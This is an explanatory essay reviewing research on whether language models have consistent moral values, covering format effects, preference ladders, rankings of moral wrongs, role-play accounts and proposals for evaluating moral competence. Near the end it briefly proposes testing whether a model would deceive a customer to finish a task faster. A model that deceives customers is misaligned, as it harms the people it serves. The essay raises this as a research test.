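Researchers can detect indifference more directly by offering it as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in the same 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

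Khan and colleagues infer that the earlier result reveals more about the format than about the model. But the neutral answer may not be more revealing, because post-training may have taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if asked outright. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly test the ten-for-one figure. They do show that GPT-4o's answers differ between the two formats, so it fails the second requirement on this question. Its forced choices would still matter if someone used it to allocate aid and gave it no neutral option.

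The same paper covers surveys of cultural values, which use much the same methods as surveys of moral views. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models, changing only whether the answer scale ran up or down and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the answer scale could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model had the values of a different country.

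In a hiring exercise, Khan and colleagues also had models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions. They recommend that researchers who run such surveys register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results by varying the format.

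### Improving one of the options

Someone who would rather have a generator than a bicycle should also prefer a better generator to the same bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single feature, which made a ladder of seven steps. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

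The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, half in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model (100 × 30), each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. A curve passed if it never fell:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3 \le p_4 \le p_5 \le p_6 \le p_7$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of answers that chose step *t*. The table gives the share of curves that passed and, separately, the share that showed a statistically significant trend across the steps.

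| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
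| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Across the 16 configurations tested, 59.5% of curves passed on average. Reasoning raised the scores of five of these six models but lowered GLM-4.5's. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, which seems to conflict with the claim that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

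When the researchers compared the steps of a ladder, models chose the better step about 97% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. In the worst cases, a model would choose the generator over the bicycle, the better generator over the ordinary one, and the bicycle over the better generator. Many failures are milder. If the rate of choosing the generator falls from 90% to 80% as the generator improves, the model still prefers either generator to the bicycle.

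The test is strict because a curve fails if it dips even once. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder's statement rises steadily through 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If its 20 answers at each step were independent draws, roughly 60% of its measured curves would dip by chance alone. Most of the real choices were nearly unanimous, which makes chance dips less likely, but close comparisons could still fail by chance.

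The test is lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without clearly rising. A flat curve may be sensible, for example because no improvement to a generator would outweigh saving a species. But reasoning also made significant trends less common in all six models, so part of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered ones.

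A model's choices can fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula well even if the model sometimes chooses an improved option less often. Suppose the generator's utility is 1 above the bicycle's and the formula's denominator is 1, so the model chooses the generator 84% of the time. If the better generator's utility is 1.2 above the bicycle's but varies more, making the denominator 1.5, the model will choose it only 79% of the time (Φ(0.8)). The two papers can therefore both be right. Ajayi and colleagues found that a ladder's steps helped to predict held-out choices, so the models did respond to the improvements. The models' preferences seem to be consistent across large differences between options but unreliable across small ones.

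Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The idea is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

### Ranking moral wrongs

The ladders mostly concern politics, money and well-being. *Do large language models rank moral values?*, a 2026 paper by Wasson, Song and colleagues, tests moral judgments directly. Each scenario describes a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Five models, with reasoning switched off, had to choose the worse of two violations. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of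 each answer directly from the model rather than estimating it from repeated samples.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking from worst to least bad matched the more probable answer on every pair. In only 8 sets did the model follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those. Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure. It is still far more order than chance would produce. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while their 21 pairs can be settled in about 2.1 million ways, so coin tosses would fit a single ranking about 0.24% of the time.

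However, the models' choices depended on the order of the two scenarios, which undermines this result. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Sometimes a different choice on one close pair would have been enough to cause the change, but in one of Grok's sets the ranking almost completely reversed. A bias towards one position could cause such a reversal. If the pairs followed a fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first scenario would produce a perfect ranking in one order and its exact reverse in the other.

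Averaging all 12 sets for each model made the problem disappear. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people in an earlier study had ranked them. Yet for three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A made-up example shows how averaging can create order:

| Order of scenarios | Injury worse than desecration | Desecration worse than disloyalty | Injury worse than disloyalty |
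|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Reversed | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 55% |

The judgments in each of the first two rows form a cycle. In the original order, injury is judged worse than desecration, desecration worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than injury. But the averages form a ranking with no cycle, so researchers who average over question forms should also report the results for each form.

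The averages partly reflect a real pattern, since physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 individual rankings. But people had rated the physical-harm scenarios as more severe than the disloyalty scenarios at every level, so the models may have been ranking these particular acts rather than the principles behind them.

### Values in short and long answers

If a model has steady values, the same ones should appear whether it answers in a word or at length. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested this with 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it expresses values such as honesty and courage, and keeping quiet expresses privacy and independence. The researchers inferred a model's priorities among 301 values from the actions it chose, using a method designed to rate video-game players from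 team match results. They also asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance and scored each value by how early it appeared.

The priorities from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long ones, though alignment training modestly improved the agreement. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and GPT-4o assigned the values to the arguments. The method explains less convincingly why five arguments gave noticeably different priorities from ten or twenty, since the task was otherwise the same.

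Huang, by contrast, found that models' choices in free text correlated strongly with their rating-scale stances. Nair and Wang used models from five older families, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, which may explain some of the difference. They also measured something more abstract. A model might reliably say that Emma should disclose her condition without having a fixed ranking of honesty and privacy, and the same is probably true of many people.

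### One speaker or many characters

Perhaps there is no single speaker whose view could be stable. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can answer without choosing an object, as long as at least one object fits all its answers, and at the end it can name any object that does. Similarly, they argue, a chatbot maintains a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

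If this is right, a model's answers should vary more between conversations than within one. Most experiments on moral judgment start a fresh conversation for every question, so the varying answers could come from different characters, each with a consistent view.

Wasson and colleagues' data provide a partial test. If each new conversation drew one character from a fixed cast, and every character had its own ranking of wrongs, the model's probabilities would have to satisfy

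$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

where *P<sub>xy</sub>* is the probability of judging *x* worse than *y*. For example, if every character judges *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, they must all judge *x* worse than *z*. A model that did so only half of the time would score 1.5 and break the limit. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

This counts against a fixed cast of characters, but not against one that changes with the prompt. A scenario about a desecrated temple might bring out different characters from one about a disloyal friend. Shanahan and his co-authors allow for this, since in their account the text so far determines which characters remain. But a cast that can change with every question could fit almost any pattern of answers, so the theory would predict very little.

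Models also play some characters badly. Khan and colleagues asked them to answer opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Post-training may also make one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. Ajayi and colleagues cite research in which such characters correspond to stable patterns inside the model. If so, it makes sense to ask what the assistant's moral views are, even if the underlying model could play many other characters.

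### People fail some of these tests too

Requiring perfect consistency only of models would be unfair. People sometimes reverse their verdict on a dilemma within a week, and even professional philosophers' verdicts shift with the order of the cases. Few would conclude that these people have no moral views. Ajayi and colleagues did not test their ladders on people, so nobody knows whether people would score 60% or 95%. Khan and colleagues did have a human comparison for one of their tests, which measured whether a few cultural values predict the rest. They did not, either in models or in countries' survey results.

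Models do not always compare well with people. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that human moral judgments can be ranked consistently, although that research pooled people's answers, and they warn that pooling can itself create a ranking. Some failures in models also have no known human equivalent. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, relabelling two options reversed nearly all of Llama 2's apparent values. It is hard to imagine a person's preference for saving pedestrians depending on whether that option was called "(B)".

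People also show their moral views by defending them for years, making sacrifices for them and feeling guilty when they fall short. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, while nothing comparable is true of a model. It therefore denies that current models have full moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could meet all five of the earlier requirements and still lack these. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's advice will be the same tomorrow only needs to know whether it meets those five.

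People have values even though their moral judgments are sometimes inconsistent, so a single reversal doesn't prove that a model has none. Researchers still need positive evidence to establish that models have values, and the amount may differ from topic to topic.

### What would count as evidence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues discuss what such evidence would look like in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). A model that has memorised good answers to the trolley problem performs well on it but may fail on a case that only looks similar. UAB, one author's university, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that would call for evidence of competence.

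Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning morally or reproducing patterns in its training data. The second is that a moral decision properly depends on many considerations, some of them not moral. The third is moral pluralism, since people around the world who use the same model disagree about ethics.

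They recommend combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios could serve as an adversarial test, because a model that relies on familiar wording will miss the change from a neighbour to a mosquito. A confirmatory test would check for the pattern of answers expected from a competent model. For example, a model that rejects an operation, citing lack of consent, should change its verdict when the patient consents but not when the hospital's name changes.

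*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) develops the second half of that idea by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after an irrelevant change. This avoids using one language model to judge another, which the paper likens to students marking each other's homework. Stability alone is not enough, though, since a model could overlook the patient's refusal every time. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise proposes examining the structure of a model's judgments before comparing them with any human standard.

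*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that language models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. This seriously challenges the view that models only imitate the surface of moral language. But it doesn't show that they hold moral views, since a skilled debating coach can set out the best considerations on both sides without holding either position. Holding a view also requires that the reasons lead to the same verdict when only the wording changes.

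Evidence about how models act is the scarcest. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions and Khan and colleagues' hiring exercise come closest to providing it, but in both, the model only says what it would choose. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' self-reported values failed to predict even their later judgments, let alone their actions. A better test would give a model a task it could finish faster by, for example, deceiving a customer, then compare what it did with its judgment of the same deception in a separate conversation.

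Pluralism complicates the search for a single ranking. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model could properly give a Catholic hospital and a secular one different advice about assisted suicide. Its view would consist partly of a rule about whose commitments apply. Researchers could test for this rule by checking that the model's advice changes with the hospital's commitments but stays the same when the order of the options is reversed.
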